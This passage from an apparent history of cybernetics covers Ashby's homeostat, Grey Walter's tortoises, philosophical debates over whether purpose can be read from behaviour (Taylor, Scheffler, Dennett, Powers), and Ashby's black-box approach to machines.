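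An ordinary governor has only the fast loop, and an engineer must choose its constants. Ashby added a slow loop. Each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions, and each position set different directions and strengths for the currents entering that unit. Ashby took the values from a printed table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the switch moved one position, then another every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. The four switches together allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 wirings.

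The search was random only in the sense that nobody had arranged the values to suit a particular task. The switches stepped in a fixed order, and their positions and the angles of the magnets determined everything that followed.

Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. He defined it as a system whose present state fully determines what it does next and which contains many step-functions, variables that stay constant until the system reaches a critical state and then jump to a new value. In the homeostat, the step-functions were the switch settings. If the critical states surround a safe region, any wiring that drives the magnets out of it is changed, and wiring that holds them inside stays in place. An ordinary stable system returns to its goal after a disturbance, whereas an ultrastable one can also recover after someone has upset the arrangement that used to bring it back. Ashby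 admitted that the rule was not rigorously true, since one can invent odd cases in which the switching stops but the system is not really stable.

### Reversed connections

In the simplest demonstration, Ashby fed one unit's output back to itself through its stepping switch. When he pushed the magnet aside, it returned to the centre. He then reversed a connection, and the magnet moved away from the centre until the switch stepped to a new setting, which happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back.

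With two units, Ashby set the first unit's effect on the second by hand and let the switch set the second's effect on the first. After he reversed the connection he controlled, the switch reached a setting that reversed the other one, as in the calculation with *a* and *b*. He compared this to a rat that has learned to find food down the right fork of a maze and must then learn to turn left.

Ashby thought of a further test only after the machine was complete. He joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. The system became unstable, and the switches stepped until it was stable again. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the system lost its stability, because the new wiring worked only with the fibre in place.

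He also imagined an automatic pilot connected the wrong way round to the ailerons, the flaps that roll an aircraft. An ordinary automatic pilot connected this way would increase any small roll until the aircraft crashed. A homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but it would then change its own wiring and recover if it found a good setting in time.

The demonstrations needed only a few attempts because the task was easy. In the example with two magnets, every pair of values with opposite signs is stable, so choosing the signs at random succeeds at least half the time. The machine had 390,625 wirings to choose from, but that number does not measure how hard its problem was.

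Someone who recorded only the magnets, and not the hidden switches, would see the machine behave regularly in one way and later, without any visible cause, regularly in another. Ashby thought this settled a dispute over whether living things are strictly determined or can change spontaneously, because the first side was describing all the variables and the second only those in view. He also proved a converse, that if an isolated machine shows several regular forms of behaviour, it must contain step-functions that the observer has not recorded. An observer can therefore infer from behaviour that a hidden state exists, but not whether a telephone switch or a nerve cell holds it.

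### Was it learning?

Ashby presented *Homeostasis* at the ninth Macy conference in 1952. Bigelow asked how the machine's chance discovery of an equilibrium resembled learning. Ashby replied that he did not think it mattered, and that Bigelow's opinion was as good as his own. Bigelow also doubted that the model had any relation to the nervous system, saying that it might be a beautiful replica of something but nobody could tell what.

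Nine years earlier, Bigelow had co-written the paper that defined purpose by behaviour and set internal structure aside. Ashby followed that paper's method in his reply, arguing that if two things behave alike, it matters little whether one calls the behaviour learning. The reply fails if they behave differently, and Ashby described two large differences between the homeostat and living learners in his own book. A puppy grows steadier on its legs day by day, but the homeostat failed completely until the trial on which it succeeded completely. A child who learns two times three does not forget two times two, but the homeostat usually lost its adaptation to one environment when it adapted to another, and had to start again from nothing when it returned to the first.

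Ashby thought other failures supported his case, because animals share them. If one position of the magnets released a powerful spring that dragged them away, the homeostat could not avoid that position, because nothing went wrong until it got there. For the same reason, an animal cannot avoid a tasteless poison. Ashby also cited a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain and so, in his terms, reached no critical state before she was injured. Her mother had more than once found her leaning unconcernedly against a hot stove.

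These parallels are real but only weakly support Ashby's particular mechanism, because any creature that changes its behavior only after harm has begun cannot protect itself from harm that comes without warning, whether it responds by trying new connections at random or by working out a better plan.

### The time a search takes

Ashby regarded the length of the search as the most serious difficulty. Suppose that a wiring has one chance in ten of being stable in a given environment, that the chances for different environments are independent, and that the machine tries ten wirings a second. One environment then takes a second on average. A wiring that suits N environments at once takes

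t = (1/10) × 10^N seconds.

This is 100 seconds for three environments and 10¹⁹ seconds for twenty. Ashby gave the second figure as 3,200,000,000 centuries and concluded, "Evidently our brains do not use this method".

The time a search takes depends heavily on whether the system can keep a partial success. Take 1,000 parts, each of which has a chance of 1/2 of finding a good setting in any second. If all must succeed in the same second, and any failure sends every part back to the start, the chance of success in any second is 1 in 2^1000. If the parts search one after another and each keeps its success, each takes 2 seconds on average, for a total of 2,000 seconds. If all search together and keep their successes, about half of those still searching finish in each second, and the last part finishes after a little over 11 seconds on average. The same reasoning applies to Ashby's twenty environments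 if a separate part can deal with each one.

| Method | 1,000 parts, chance 1/2, one try a second | Ashby's 20 environments, chance 1/10, ten tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed at once | 2^1000, about 10^301 seconds | 10^19 seconds |
| One after another, successes kept | 2,000 seconds | 20 seconds |
| All together, successes kept | about 11 seconds | about 3.5 seconds |

The first figure in the last column is Ashby's, and the other two follow from his assumptions. The figures show the same pattern as the larger example. As the number of parts increases, the wait grows exponentially if all the parts must succeed on the same try, linearly if they search one after another, and only logarithmically if they search at the same time.

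A part can keep a setting that works only if the other parts don't disturb it while they continue searching. In the homeostat, however, every magnet acted on every other, so a new setting in one unit could ruin a setting that had worked for another. Ashby thought that with 100 units instead of four, the machine would have practically no chance of finding stability.

He devoted the later part of his book to systems in which many variables stay constant for a time, so that parts of the system become temporarily independent. His example was a learner-driver, who can barely keep the car in the middle of the road and sends it towards the pavement whenever he changes gear. A skilled driver changes gear without affecting the steering. In his account, adaptation requires cutting some connections as well as making others.

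Ashby had earlier recommended ultrastability for large systems because it required so little design. An ordinary linear system with 1,000 variables needs at least 1,000 correct adjustments to be stable, while an ultrastable one needs only about six specifications. But the calculation of search time shows that the problem must still be divided into parts, and if no designer does this, the division has to come from the machine or its history.

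The first column of the table does not depend on what the 1,000 parts are made of. The number of parts and their individual chances are the same in every row. Only their organisation differs, and it makes the difference between a wait of 11 seconds and one vastly longer than the age of the universe. An observer who saw only the finished, adapted system could not tell which method had produced it.

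### Grey Walter's tortoises

William Grey Walter studied the electrical activity of the brain at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol. According to UWE's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*, he built his first two mechanical tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949. They were unreliable, and in 1951 his technician, W. J. Warren, built six better ones. In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland uses Walter's unpublished notes, a circuit diagram and a set of photographs to reconstruct how the tortoises worked.

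Walter traced the idea to a wartime talk with Kenneth Craik, who had come to him for help analysing the aiming errors of air gunners. Walter suspected that the brain's powers depended less on the number of its cells than on the richness of their connections. He estimated that 1,000 elements could be connected in about 10^300,000 ways. This is close to 2^1,000,000, or about 10^301,030, which is the number of arrangements if each of the 1,000 × 1,000 possible one-way links can be present or absent. To test the idea, he built a simple machine with two elements.

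Each tortoise had three wheels. The front wheel drove and steered, and a photocell turned with it, always facing the way the wheel was pulling. Two valves amplified the photocell's signal and worked two relays, which controlled a driving motor and a steering motor. The shell hung loosely and closed a switch when anything pushed it or when the ground tilted. Together, these parts produced four patterns of behaviour.

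| Condition | Driving motor | Steering motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sufficient light | Half speed | Full speed | Loops across the floor while the photocell sweeps round |
| Moderate light on the photocell | Full speed | Off | A run towards the light |
| Very bright light on the photocell | Full speed | Half speed | A turn away |
| Shell displaced | Alternating | Alternating | Pushing and turning until clear |

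The circuit distinguished moderate light from bright by passing the signal through the two valves in sequence. The signal from a moderate light operated the second relay only after both valves had amplified it, while the signal from a bright light was strong enough to operate the first relay after one valve.

The tortoise seldom ran straight towards a light. The steering usually stopped with the wheel at an angle, so the tortoise curved slowly off course until the light left the photocell's field of view. The steering motor then started again and turned the wheel until the photocell detected the light, and the next run began closer to the right heading. Walter described this as negative feedback, because the aiming error shrank in steps as the tortoise approached.

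The tortoise used the same two valves to respond to obstacles, and no part of the circuit was there solely for that purpose. When an obstacle moved the shell, a switch connected the output of the second valve to the input of the first, which turned the amplifier into an oscillator. The relays then changed over about once a second, so the tortoise pushed, turned and pushed again. It did not respond to light until it was clear of the obstacle.

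### What people saw in them

Walter hoped the tortoises would recharge themselves. He put a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger in a hutch. The lamp was bright enough to repel a tortoise with a fresh battery. As the battery ran down, the tortoise's valves would amplify less, so the lamp would no longer repel it and it would run into the hutch. There the charger would hold it until the battery was full and the lamp repelled it again. Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* describes the tortoises dancing near the hutch until their batteries ran low and then entering, as though they did so regularly.

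Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked completely. Photographs show Elsie entering the hutch from either side, which is evidence of light-seeking but not of anything like hunger. A BBC newsreel of 1950 shows her heading straight in, but Holland thinks someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for that shot. Walter wrote that most of the creatures, left alone, would "perish by the wayside". The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charger to the replacement.

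Walter described the tortoises' behaviour in grand terms. He credited them with free will because one of them, starting midway between two equal lights, went to one and then the other instead of getting stuck between them. It did so because its rotating photocell detected one light first. A photograph records such a trip, though Holland cannot account for the last stretch, in which the tortoise Elsie heads towards a place where there seems to be no light. Another photograph shows Elsie circling a lamp at a distance, which Walter's institute labelled a search for an optimum. Holland points out that Elsie could have traced the same path if its photocell stopped detecting the lamp each time it came near, which would mean that it had failed to reach the lamp.

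Walter made his boldest claim about how the tortoises behaved in front of a mirror. Each tortoise had a small headlamp that lit only while the steering motor ran. The lamp's reflection stopped the steering, which put the lamp out, and without the light the steering started again and relit the lamp. Walter reported a flickering dance and wrote that in an animal it "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness", as quoted in Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics*. The surviving photograph does not show that dance. Elsie carried a candle to trace her path, and its steady reflection was far brighter than the headlamp's. She seems merely to have approached the mirror, bumped into it and backed off several times.

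Even a perfect photograph would not establish self-awareness, because a lamp wired to switch off whenever light strikes a photocell will flicker in front of any mirror. A biologist who accepted such a dance as proof that an animal recognized itself would be using a test that a lamp and a relay can pass. Journalists were even less careful. One newspaper reported that the machines climbed stairs, and TIME's *Paradise Lost* called them "happy beasties". Holland nevertheless judges that the tortoises broadly did what Walter described. Their best-documented achievement was to use two valves to find a light in a cluttered room.

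### What a built machine proves

When the mathematician Alan Turing heard of Ashby's plan, he wrote to suggest simulating the homeostat on the computer he was designing instead of building a special machine. If it doesn't matter what a machine is made of, the suggestion is hard to fault, because a program that follows the same equations has the same stable and unstable wirings.

Ashby said that he built the homeostat as an objective and independent test of his reasoning. The equations assume that currents are exactly proportional to angles, but real valves and troughs of water only approximate this. The machine showed that ultrastability survives such imperfections. It also allowed tests that nobody had planned for, such as the one with the glass fibre, whereas a programmer would first have had to describe the fibre. A physical test has these advantages over a calculation, and a machine made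 of quite different materials would have them too.

Ashby wrote against people who thought a brain could not be both mechanical and adaptive. The larger use of a working machine was to prove them wrong, and one adaptive mechanism was enough. Building it from magnets and water made the evidence stronger, since nobody could credit its success to some special property of living matter. Wiener called ultrastability one of the great philosophical contributions of the day, and the British Library (2016) attributes its appeal to the idea that what only seems purposeful can come about through randomness.

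A mechanism can produce a kind of behaviour without being the one brains use, so Ashby tried to prove that organisms are ultrastable. Organisms change from one regular way of behaving to another, so by his theorem they must contain step-functions, and from this he concluded that they must be ultrastable. The conclusion nearly follows from his bare definition of ultrastability, which requires little more than a good supply of step-functions. But the homeostat worked because its switches moved only when a magnet left the safe region. The theorem does not establish that anything in an animal is arranged in that way, since a brain that switched between habits by a quite different rule would also satisfy it.

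Ashby needed anatomical evidence to make his proposal plausible for brains. He used Lorente de Nó's drawings, which show nerve cells connected in closed circuits. He argued that such a circuit will tend either to fall silent or to become fully active, and so could serve as a step-function. The drawings made it credible that brains contain suitable circuits, but they did not show these circuits changing state when an animal's essential variables neared their limits.

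Walter had met the same difficulty on paper before he built anything. He listed seven conditions for a brain of two cells, A and B: neither is active, only A is active, only B is active, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other. An onlooker could recognise the first four by watching, but Walter wrote that identifying any of the last three would require operating on the system to isolate the connections between the cells.

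## 1950–1973: Objections to reading purpose from behaviour

The philosopher Richard Taylor doubted that an observer could even tell whether a thing had a purpose. In October 1950 the journal *Philosophy of Science* printed his attack on the 1943 article, along with a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener and his response to it.

### Clocks, cars and compass needles

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, examined the 1943 definitions one at a time. If behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then a static object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. The 1943 article defined a goal by a "correlation" with something else, but it used that word only once and did not define it. In ordinary speech, any two things that stand in some mutual relation are correlated, so a clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve qualifies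 as purposeful. Its stopping coincides with the new year, and nothing in the definition rules out the new year as its goal.

Taylor also cited a compass needle. He took negative feedback to mean that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose that behaviour. A needle turned away from north fits this description because the magnetic field pulls it back.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, defended their definition with the example, quoted in Cziko's *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it. It makes very little difference to the man on the road, who should expect the same pursuit and jump the same way. But a human driver might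 brake on recognising the man as his brother, whereas a machine that steers towards any moving figure would not.

Rosenblueth and Wiener classed the compass needle's behaviour as passive, yet conceded that it seemed desirable to regard its motions as purposeful, with the resting position as the goal. The concession was meant to protect the 1943 classification but contradicts it, because under that classification only active behaviour could be purposeful. It also implies that pendulums and stones that roll into hollows are purposeful, which is close to what Taylor had charged.

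Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, thinks that many of Taylor's objections were justified but that Taylor misunderstood feedback. The 1943 article described a margin of error relative to a goal, and Taylor left the goal out of his paraphrase. The magnetic field alone determines where a compass needle comes to rest. A thermostat's action depends on how the temperature it senses compares with a reference value, so the same temperature can turn the heater on or off depending on the setting. This is a good answer to the compass objection, but it relies on a reference value inside the thermostat, which the 1943 definition did not require.

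In his rejoinder, Taylor wrote that a purposive agent must desire some future state of affairs, believe that a course of behaviour will help to bring it about, and then behave in that way. He also pointed out that the cybernetic thesis was old. Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* had reviewed a nearly identical thesis in 1917, with the same examples of the thermostat and the steam-engine governor. Perry's own provisional definition was closer to Taylor's, since it required an action to depend on its agreement with the agent's expectation.

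Taylor was right to object to the definition, because a single final condition, loosely related to something else, is not evidence of a goal. His alternative is less convincing. He allowed beliefs and desires to be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. But the evidence for that belief is that he sat down. If beliefs need not be conscious, an observer has to infer them largely from behaviour, and it is harder to say why a torpedo could not have them.

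### The empty mouse hole

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties that a better definition of "correlation" would not remove. The first is that the goal may not exist. If a cat crouches in front of a mouse hole, we naturally say that it is waiting for a mouse, even if there is no mouse. But the cat cannot reach a correlation with an animal that isn't there, and an absent mouse sends no signals to guide it.

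The cat would pounce if a mouse came out, but this does not show that it is crouching at the hole for the sake of a mouse. It would also go to a bowl of cream if someone put one down, and nobody would say that it is crouching there for the sake of cream. This leads to Scheffler's other difficulty, that several goals fit the same behaviour. The difficulty remains even when the behaviour succeeds, since a torpedo that hits a ship has also reached a particular patch of sea, the ship's engine and the source of the propeller noise.

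### Persistence and plasticity

Other writers tried to identify goals from the outside by looking for two signs, persistence and plasticity, across more than one run of the behaviour. A persistent system keeps moving towards an end despite interference, and a plastic system can reach the end from different starting points or by different routes. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite connected plasticity with the range of circumstances in which a system would reach the end. This rules out Taylor's clock, which would presumably have missed midnight if its owner had wound it an hour later.

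Gerd Sommerhoff, a theorist of biology, made the idea more exact in 1950 with what he called directive correlation. In the example of anti-aircraft fire, let p be the aircraft's position, E(p) the aim needed to hit it and R(p) the gun's actual aim. A single hit shows only that R(p) = E(p) for one value of p, which could be luck. The gun's behaviour is directed at the aircraft if the equation would also have held for a range of other positions the aircraft might have had.

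Sommerhoff later gave the example of a rat that has learned to run through a maze to a box of food. If someone floods the maze, the rat swims to the box. Swimming and running need different movements, so the rat cannot merely have learned a chain of muscular responses. Glasersfeld reports that Sommerhoff concluded that psychologists who list an animal's "responses" are really listing its goals. A recording device in a cage counts presses of a lever, whichever paw the animal uses.

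Pendulums remained a problem because they return to the middle from many starting points. Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) therefore required the variables that compensate for one another to be independent. If the thermostat in a heated room were disconnected, the outside temperature and the heater's power could take any combination of values. In a pendulum, the displacement determines the force that pulls the weight back, so one cannot change without the other. The requirement excludes pendulums, but applying it requires knowing which parts make up the system and what connects them.

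Persistence and plasticity do not show which goal a system has. The rat that swims to the food also swims to the corner where the food is. Both descriptions are true wherever the rat starts, and only moving the food would show whether its goal is the food or the corner.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked instead when it is useful to treat something as having a goal. His article "Intentional Systems" (1971) distinguished three ways of predicting a chess-playing computer's moves. From the physical stance, one calculates what its circuits will do from their present state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one predicts its moves from its program, assuming that the machine works as designed. From the intentional stance, one assumes that it wants to win and knows the position on the board, and predicts that it will make the most rational move.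 The intentional stance is usually the only practical one for a human playing against a good program, and it requires no knowledge of the machine's material or internal organisation.

On this view, the predictions justify attributing a goal. The view handles the empty mouse hole well, because the predictor attributes a belief along with the goal, and beliefs can be false. If the cat wants a mouse and believes that one is inside, we can predict that it will stay and that it will pounce if something stirs. Attributing a desire for cream would not predict that it will sit in front of a hole.

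The intentional stance also does not make every object an agent in any useful sense. Dennett later imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Attributing this belief and desire to the lectern lets us predict correctly that it will stay put, but anyone could have predicted that without them.

Philosophers have disagreed about whether the goal is then real. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are internal states that cause behaviour. If he is right, successful prediction is evidence that a system has a goal, but the system has one only if it has the right internal states, and a system without them might be just as predictable. In "Real Patterns" (1991) Dennett replied that a pattern is real if it allows predictions that would otherwise require a much longer description. A Martian who predicted a stockbroker's order by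 calculating the motion of every particle would miss that the broker could have placed the same order by telephone or by letter. Dennett accepted that two attributions might sometimes predict equally well, and thought no deeper fact would then decide between them.

Dennett gives a good reason for talking about goals when the predictions succeed, but people also use goals to predict what will happen in new circumstances. The description "It wants the room at 20 degrees" fitted both of the earlier thermostats all winter. When someone opened a window, it failed for the one with its thermometer in the street, which could not register that the room had cooled.

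### Control of perception

William Powers treated the goal as a signal inside the organism. In the 1950s Powers, a physicist and electrical engineer, developed a feedback theory of human behaviour with the physicist Robert Clark and the psychologist Robert McFarland while working at a Veterans Administration hospital in Chicago. His 1973 book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, set out what became known as perceptual control theory.

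Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, gives the example of a car's cruise control, which controls what it senses rather than what it does. It holds the speed at, say, 65 miles per hour by changing the flow of fuel. It senses only how fast the wheels turn and cannot detect a hill, a headwind, a heavy trailer or a fouled spark plug, yet it compensates for all of them by varying the fuel. Someone who knows the setting can predict when the car will arrive, but not how much fuel it will burn.

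Powers called the sensed signal a perception, whether or not anyone is conscious of it. The distinction between the signal and the outside world matters when the sensor is wrong. If a cruise control is set to 65 miles per hour and the speedometer reads 5 too high, the car travels at 60, and the cruise control makes no correction because the reading matches the setting.

In Wiener's diagrams the reference value enters from outside, as it does when a driver presses a button to set a car's speed. Human drivers set their own reference values. A driver who sees a speed-limit sign may slow down, ignore it, or speed up to annoy his passenger. Powers proposed that the nervous system contains a hierarchy of control systems, with eleven levels in humans. The lowest act on muscles, and higher ones set the reference values of those below them. Cziko gives the example of a Mr Smith who walks to a shop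 for a newspaper. Lower levels, such as reaching the door and counting out coins, explain how he gets it, while higher levels, such as checking share prices and saving for retirement, explain why he wants it.

Fever provides a simpler example of a changing reference value. At the start of a fever, a person whose temperature is already above normal may shiver and reach for a blanket. When the fever breaks, the same person sweats, though their temperature may be the same as when they shivered. The difference makes sense if the body first raises its reference value and later lowers it.

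Powers's account answers Scheffler's first difficulty without appealing to rationality. The cat needs a reference value for something it would perceive on catching a mouse, and that value can exist even if there is no mouse. But the claim that the nervous system has such reference signals, and exactly eleven levels, is a hypothesis. Powers needed evidence of what an organism controls, and he proposed a way to get it.

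### The test for the controlled variable

The controlled variable is the quantity that the organism keeps near a reference value. To find it, an investigator guesses a candidate, predicts how far a disturbance would move it if the organism did nothing, applies the disturbance, and compares the result with the prediction. If the candidate moves as far as expected, the organism is not controlling it. If it moves much less, the investigator tries to find out what action opposed the disturbance and how the organism senses the variable.

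One of Powers's demonstrations needs two rubber bands knotted together. An experimenter holds one end, and a subject holds the other and tries to keep the knot above a dot. With equal bands, the knot moves by the average of the two hands' movements:

knot = (experimenter's hand + subject's hand) / 2.

The experimenter pulls 20 millimetres to the right. If the subject's hand stayed still, the knot would move 10 millimetres, but it moves only 1. The subject's hand must have moved 18 millimetres to the left, because (20 − 18)/2 = 1. The loop has reduced the effect of the disturbance by a factor of ten, and since that factor is 1 + L, the loop gain is 9, the same as in the first heated room. The position of the experimenter's hand fails the same test, because the subject does nothing to bring it back.

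An onlooker who ignored the knot would see one hand go right and the other go left, and would record a stimulus and a response. If the subject's band is twice as stiff as the experimenter's, the knot moves by one third of the experimenter's movement plus two thirds of the subject's. A subject who keeps the knot exactly on the dot then moves half as far as the experimenter, rather than the same distance as with equal bands, so the "response" has halved although only the bands have changed. Powers, in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), argued on such grounds that stimulus and response are a special case and that control is far more likely. He thought that one of the blunders that had delayed cybernetics in psychology was studying people as parts of machines while describing the human part in the conventional way. The wartime research on gunners is open to this complaint when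 it treats the error on the sight as a stimulus and the hand's movement as the response.

The test can also distinguish between goals that fit the same behaviour, which was Scheffler's second difficulty. For example, someone might adjust the width of a 10 by 10 rectangle to keep its "size" constant as the height changes. A person controlling the area keeps width × height at 100, while one controlling the perimeter keeps width + height at 20. If the height rises to 10.5, the two widths are 9.52 and 9.5, too close to tell apart. If it rises to 16, they are 6.25 and 4. The disturbance must be large enough, and of the right kind, for the possible goals to require noticeably different behaviour.

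Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, showed readers of the computer magazine *BYTE* how to look for controlled variables in an experiment with a human subject. The results are harder to interpret outside such experiments. Cziko suggests offering Mr Smith a lift to find out whether he is walking for exercise. If he refuses, he may want the exercise, or he may dislike accepting lifts from strangers. The offer disturbs several possible goals at once, so further tests would have to separate them. The test can rule out a proposed goal, but it can't reveal one that nobody has thought to test for.

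### A marble in a bowl

A marble at the bottom of a bowl also returns to its place after a push. Suppose a steady push moves it 10 millimetres in a shallow bowl but only 1 millimetre in a bowl whose sides rise ten times as steeply. These figures are the same as for the knot, and they fit the same equation, since the extra steepness divides the displacement by 1 + L, with L = 9.

Powers's method avoids the seemingly odd conclusion that the marble defends its position, provided the investigator calculates the expected movement correctly. An investigator who includes the slope of the steep bowl will expect the marble to move 1 millimetre and observe that it does, so the marble fails the test. In the demonstration with the rubber bands, the calculation included the bands but left out the subject's reaction. To calculate what would happen if the system did nothing, the investigator must first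 decide which parts belong to the system and which to its surroundings, and may not know this when the object is unfamiliar.

Checking the energy source helps distinguish goal-directed systems from others that return after a disturbance. Whoever pushes the marble up the side of the bowl supplies the energy that brings it back. The subject with the rubber band gets energy from food, and the heated room gets it from fuel, so neither relies on energy from the disturbance. But a separate energy supply is not enough to make a system goal-directed. A table-tennis ball can hover in the jet of air from a hairdryer and return after a gentle push. The hairdryer uses electricity, but nothing in it measures where the ball is.

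The investigator can therefore interfere with sensing. The subject cannot feel where the knot is, so if a screen hides it, the next pull should move it the full 10 millimetres. Covering a thermostat's thermometer with a warm cloth should make the room go cold. The marble and the hairdryer have no sensing to interfere with.

The remaining check, which has to be used together with the others, concerns action. The subject's hand moves left when the experimenter pulls right, and if someone holds that hand still, the knot is no longer protected from the pull. The hairdryer blows equally hard wherever the ball is. The bowl is less clear, because its sideways force on the marble grows as the marble climbs. But this force depends directly on the marble's position and draws on no separate supply of energy, which excludes the bowl.

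None of them depends on what the system is made of, but they do require the investigator to find where energy enters, which part senses and which part acts. These are facts about internal organisation, which the 1943 method had left out. In a person, some of these parts are easy to reach, since the eyes and hands are on the outside. The reference values that Powers's higher levels send to the lower ones are hard to reach, and an investigator cannot block them with a screen.

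## 1956: Ashby's case for ignoring materials

An investigator may have to find the parts of a system that sense and act to check whether it has a goal. Ross Ashby, the psychiatrist who had built the homeostat, thought a general science of machines should begin without such knowledge. He argued this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a book for biologists, psychologists and sociologists who had put off studying cybernetics because they believed it required electronics and advanced mathematics. He gave good reasons for ignoring what a machine is made of, but most of them do not justify ignoring its internal organisation.

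### What a machine does

Books on the theory of machines usually described levers and cogs. Ashby replaced the question "what is this thing?" with "what does it do?" His theory treats a regular oscillation the same way whether the variable is the position of a point on a wheel or a voltage in a circuit. He called this approach "functional and behaviouristic". Here "functional" refers to what a system does, whereas in the 1943 article it referred to a system's insides.

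The wheel and the circuit show that different materials can produce the same behaviour, but not that an observer can answer every question about behaviour from outside. Whether the swing will continue after a part breaks is also a question about what the machine does, and the answer depends on how the parts are connected.

Ashby compared cybernetics with geometry. People once distrusted any shape they could not draw or build. Mathematicians later studied shapes that no earthly object has, and the familiar ones became special cases of a wider theory. Ashby likewise wanted a theory of "all possible machines", including those that neither people nor nature had yet made. He pointed out that physicists already worked this way when they studied a spring without mass, which nobody can make but which helps to explain a watch.

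Ashby's comparison with geometry supports ignoring what a machine is made of, but not how it is arranged. A triangle has the same angles in chalk as in steel, but geometers still study how its sides meet. Ashby's theory also depends on arrangement, because he can tell possible machines apart only by listing each one's states and which state follows which.

Considering all possible machines also changes the questions one asks about a real one. Biologists had studied why a rabbit's egg develops at all, and had found that it has the enzymes to burn fat for energy. Ashby took the energy for granted and asked why the egg becomes a rabbit and not a dog, a fish or a tumour. He described cybernetics as the study of systems "open to energy but closed to information and control". The theorist can ignore where the energy comes from but must record every signal that passes between the parts, so the subject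 includes a system's internal organisation.

Taking energy for granted is reasonable only when there is enough of it. In 1948 Warren McCulloch, who chaired the Macy conferences, estimated that ten million vacuum tubes could match a human brain, since a tube works about a thousand times as fast as a neuron. He added that they would need Niagara Falls to power them and the Niagara River to carry away the heat. A brain made of tubes might follow the same plan as one made of cells, but it would be too large to fit in a head.

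A shared vocabulary was another advantage. Engineers described servomechanisms in words that suggested automatic pilots and hydraulic brakes, while doctors described the cerebellum in the language of the dissecting room and the bedside. Ashby thought these associations hid what a servomechanism and a reflex have in common. Shared words such as "feedback" and "coupling" describe how parts act on one another, whatever the parts are made of. He claimed only that discoveries in one field can suggest ideas in another, not that they can prove them. The comparison of a patient's swinging hand with an unstable machine is one such suggestion.

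The remaining argument concerns systems as complex as the cerebral cortex, an ant-hill or an economy. For a century scientists had accepted the rule of varying one factor at a time. That method fails in these systems because changing one factor immediately changes many others, so an investigator cannot isolate the parts and examine them one by one. This is a practical reason not to study internal organisation, and it does not imply that the organisation makes no difference.

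Ashby credited the discovery of this problem to the statistician Ronald Fisher's field experiments in the 1920s. Fisher solved it by varying several factors together in planned combinations, which can reveal how they are related. If one fertiliser alone adds 2 sacks of grain to a harvest, another alone adds 1, and both together add 6, the extra 3 sacks show that the fertilisers interact.

### The sealed box

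The term "black box" came from electrical engineering. Ashby gives the example of a secret bomb-sight in a sealed case. When one became defective, someone had to decide, without opening the case, whether to send it for repair or scrap it.

Physicists learned the same habit from wartime work on radar. Galison (2001), in *Pragmatism at War*, describes how they first tried to calculate the electric and magnetic fields throughout the hollow copper parts that guided radar waves, but the shapes were too complicated and the engineers kept changing them. Radio engineers had an easier method. They represented a loudspeaker by an "equivalent circuit" with the same relation between input and output, without calculating how its cardboard vibrates. The resistors and coils in that circuit need not correspond to anything inside the loudspeaker.

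Ashby generalised the problem by imagining a box that has fallen from a flying saucer. The experimenter can only act on it and record what happens. At 11.18 he does nothing and the box hums at 240 cycles per second. At 11.19 he pushes a switch and the hum rises to 480. Ashby called such a record a protocol, and held that everything an observer can learn about the box can be obtained by rearranging the protocol.

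In one of his examples, a box has two inputs, α and β, and four visible states, f, g, h and j. A record of 17 successive moments contains 16 transitions. Sorting them gives this table.

| State now | Next state with input α | Next state with input β |
|---|---|---|
| f | f | h |
| g | j | not observed |
| h | j | h |
| j | f | f |

Whenever the same state and input recurred, the same state followed, so the box behaved predictably throughout the record. The table has no entry for state g with input β because the box started in g and never returned to it. No entry in the table leads to g, so the experimenter cannot go back and try β. Ashby's most dramatic example of such a state is an unexploded enemy mine. Another is an animal that has not yet learned something, although a psychologist can use a new animal instead.

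### Machines with the same pattern

Two very different machines can respond identically to every input. In the mechanical one that Ashby describes, an experimenter turns an axle to an angle u. A spring connects the axle to a heavy wheel, which turns in a trough of liquid, and a dial shows the wheel's angle v. The spring pulls the wheel in proportion to u − v, and the liquid resists in proportion to the wheel's speed. If M is the wheel's inertia, F the friction and S the stiffness of the spring, then

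M × (acceleration of v) + F × (speed of v) + S × v = S × u.

The electrical machine has a coil, a resistor and a capacitor in series. The experimenter applies a voltage x, and a meter shows y, the total charge that has flowed. The three components share the voltage between them, so if L is the inductance of the coil, R the resistance and C the capacitance,

L × (acceleration of y) + R × (speed of y) + y / C = x.

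Take M = 2, F = 4 and S = 10, and divide the first equation by 10. Then choose L = 0.2, R = 0.4 and C = 1. Both equations become

0.2 × (acceleration of output) + 0.4 × (speed of output) + output = input.

The roots in Maxwell's test are −1 ± 2i, so both machines oscillate and settle. If the experimenter suddenly changes the input from 0 to 1, each output overshoots to about 1.21 after 1.6 seconds and then swings around 1 with shrinking amplitude. If the middle of each machine were covered, the experimenter could not tell them apart with any sequence of inputs. An engineer can therefore build the circuit to find out how the wheel will move, which is how an analogue computer works.

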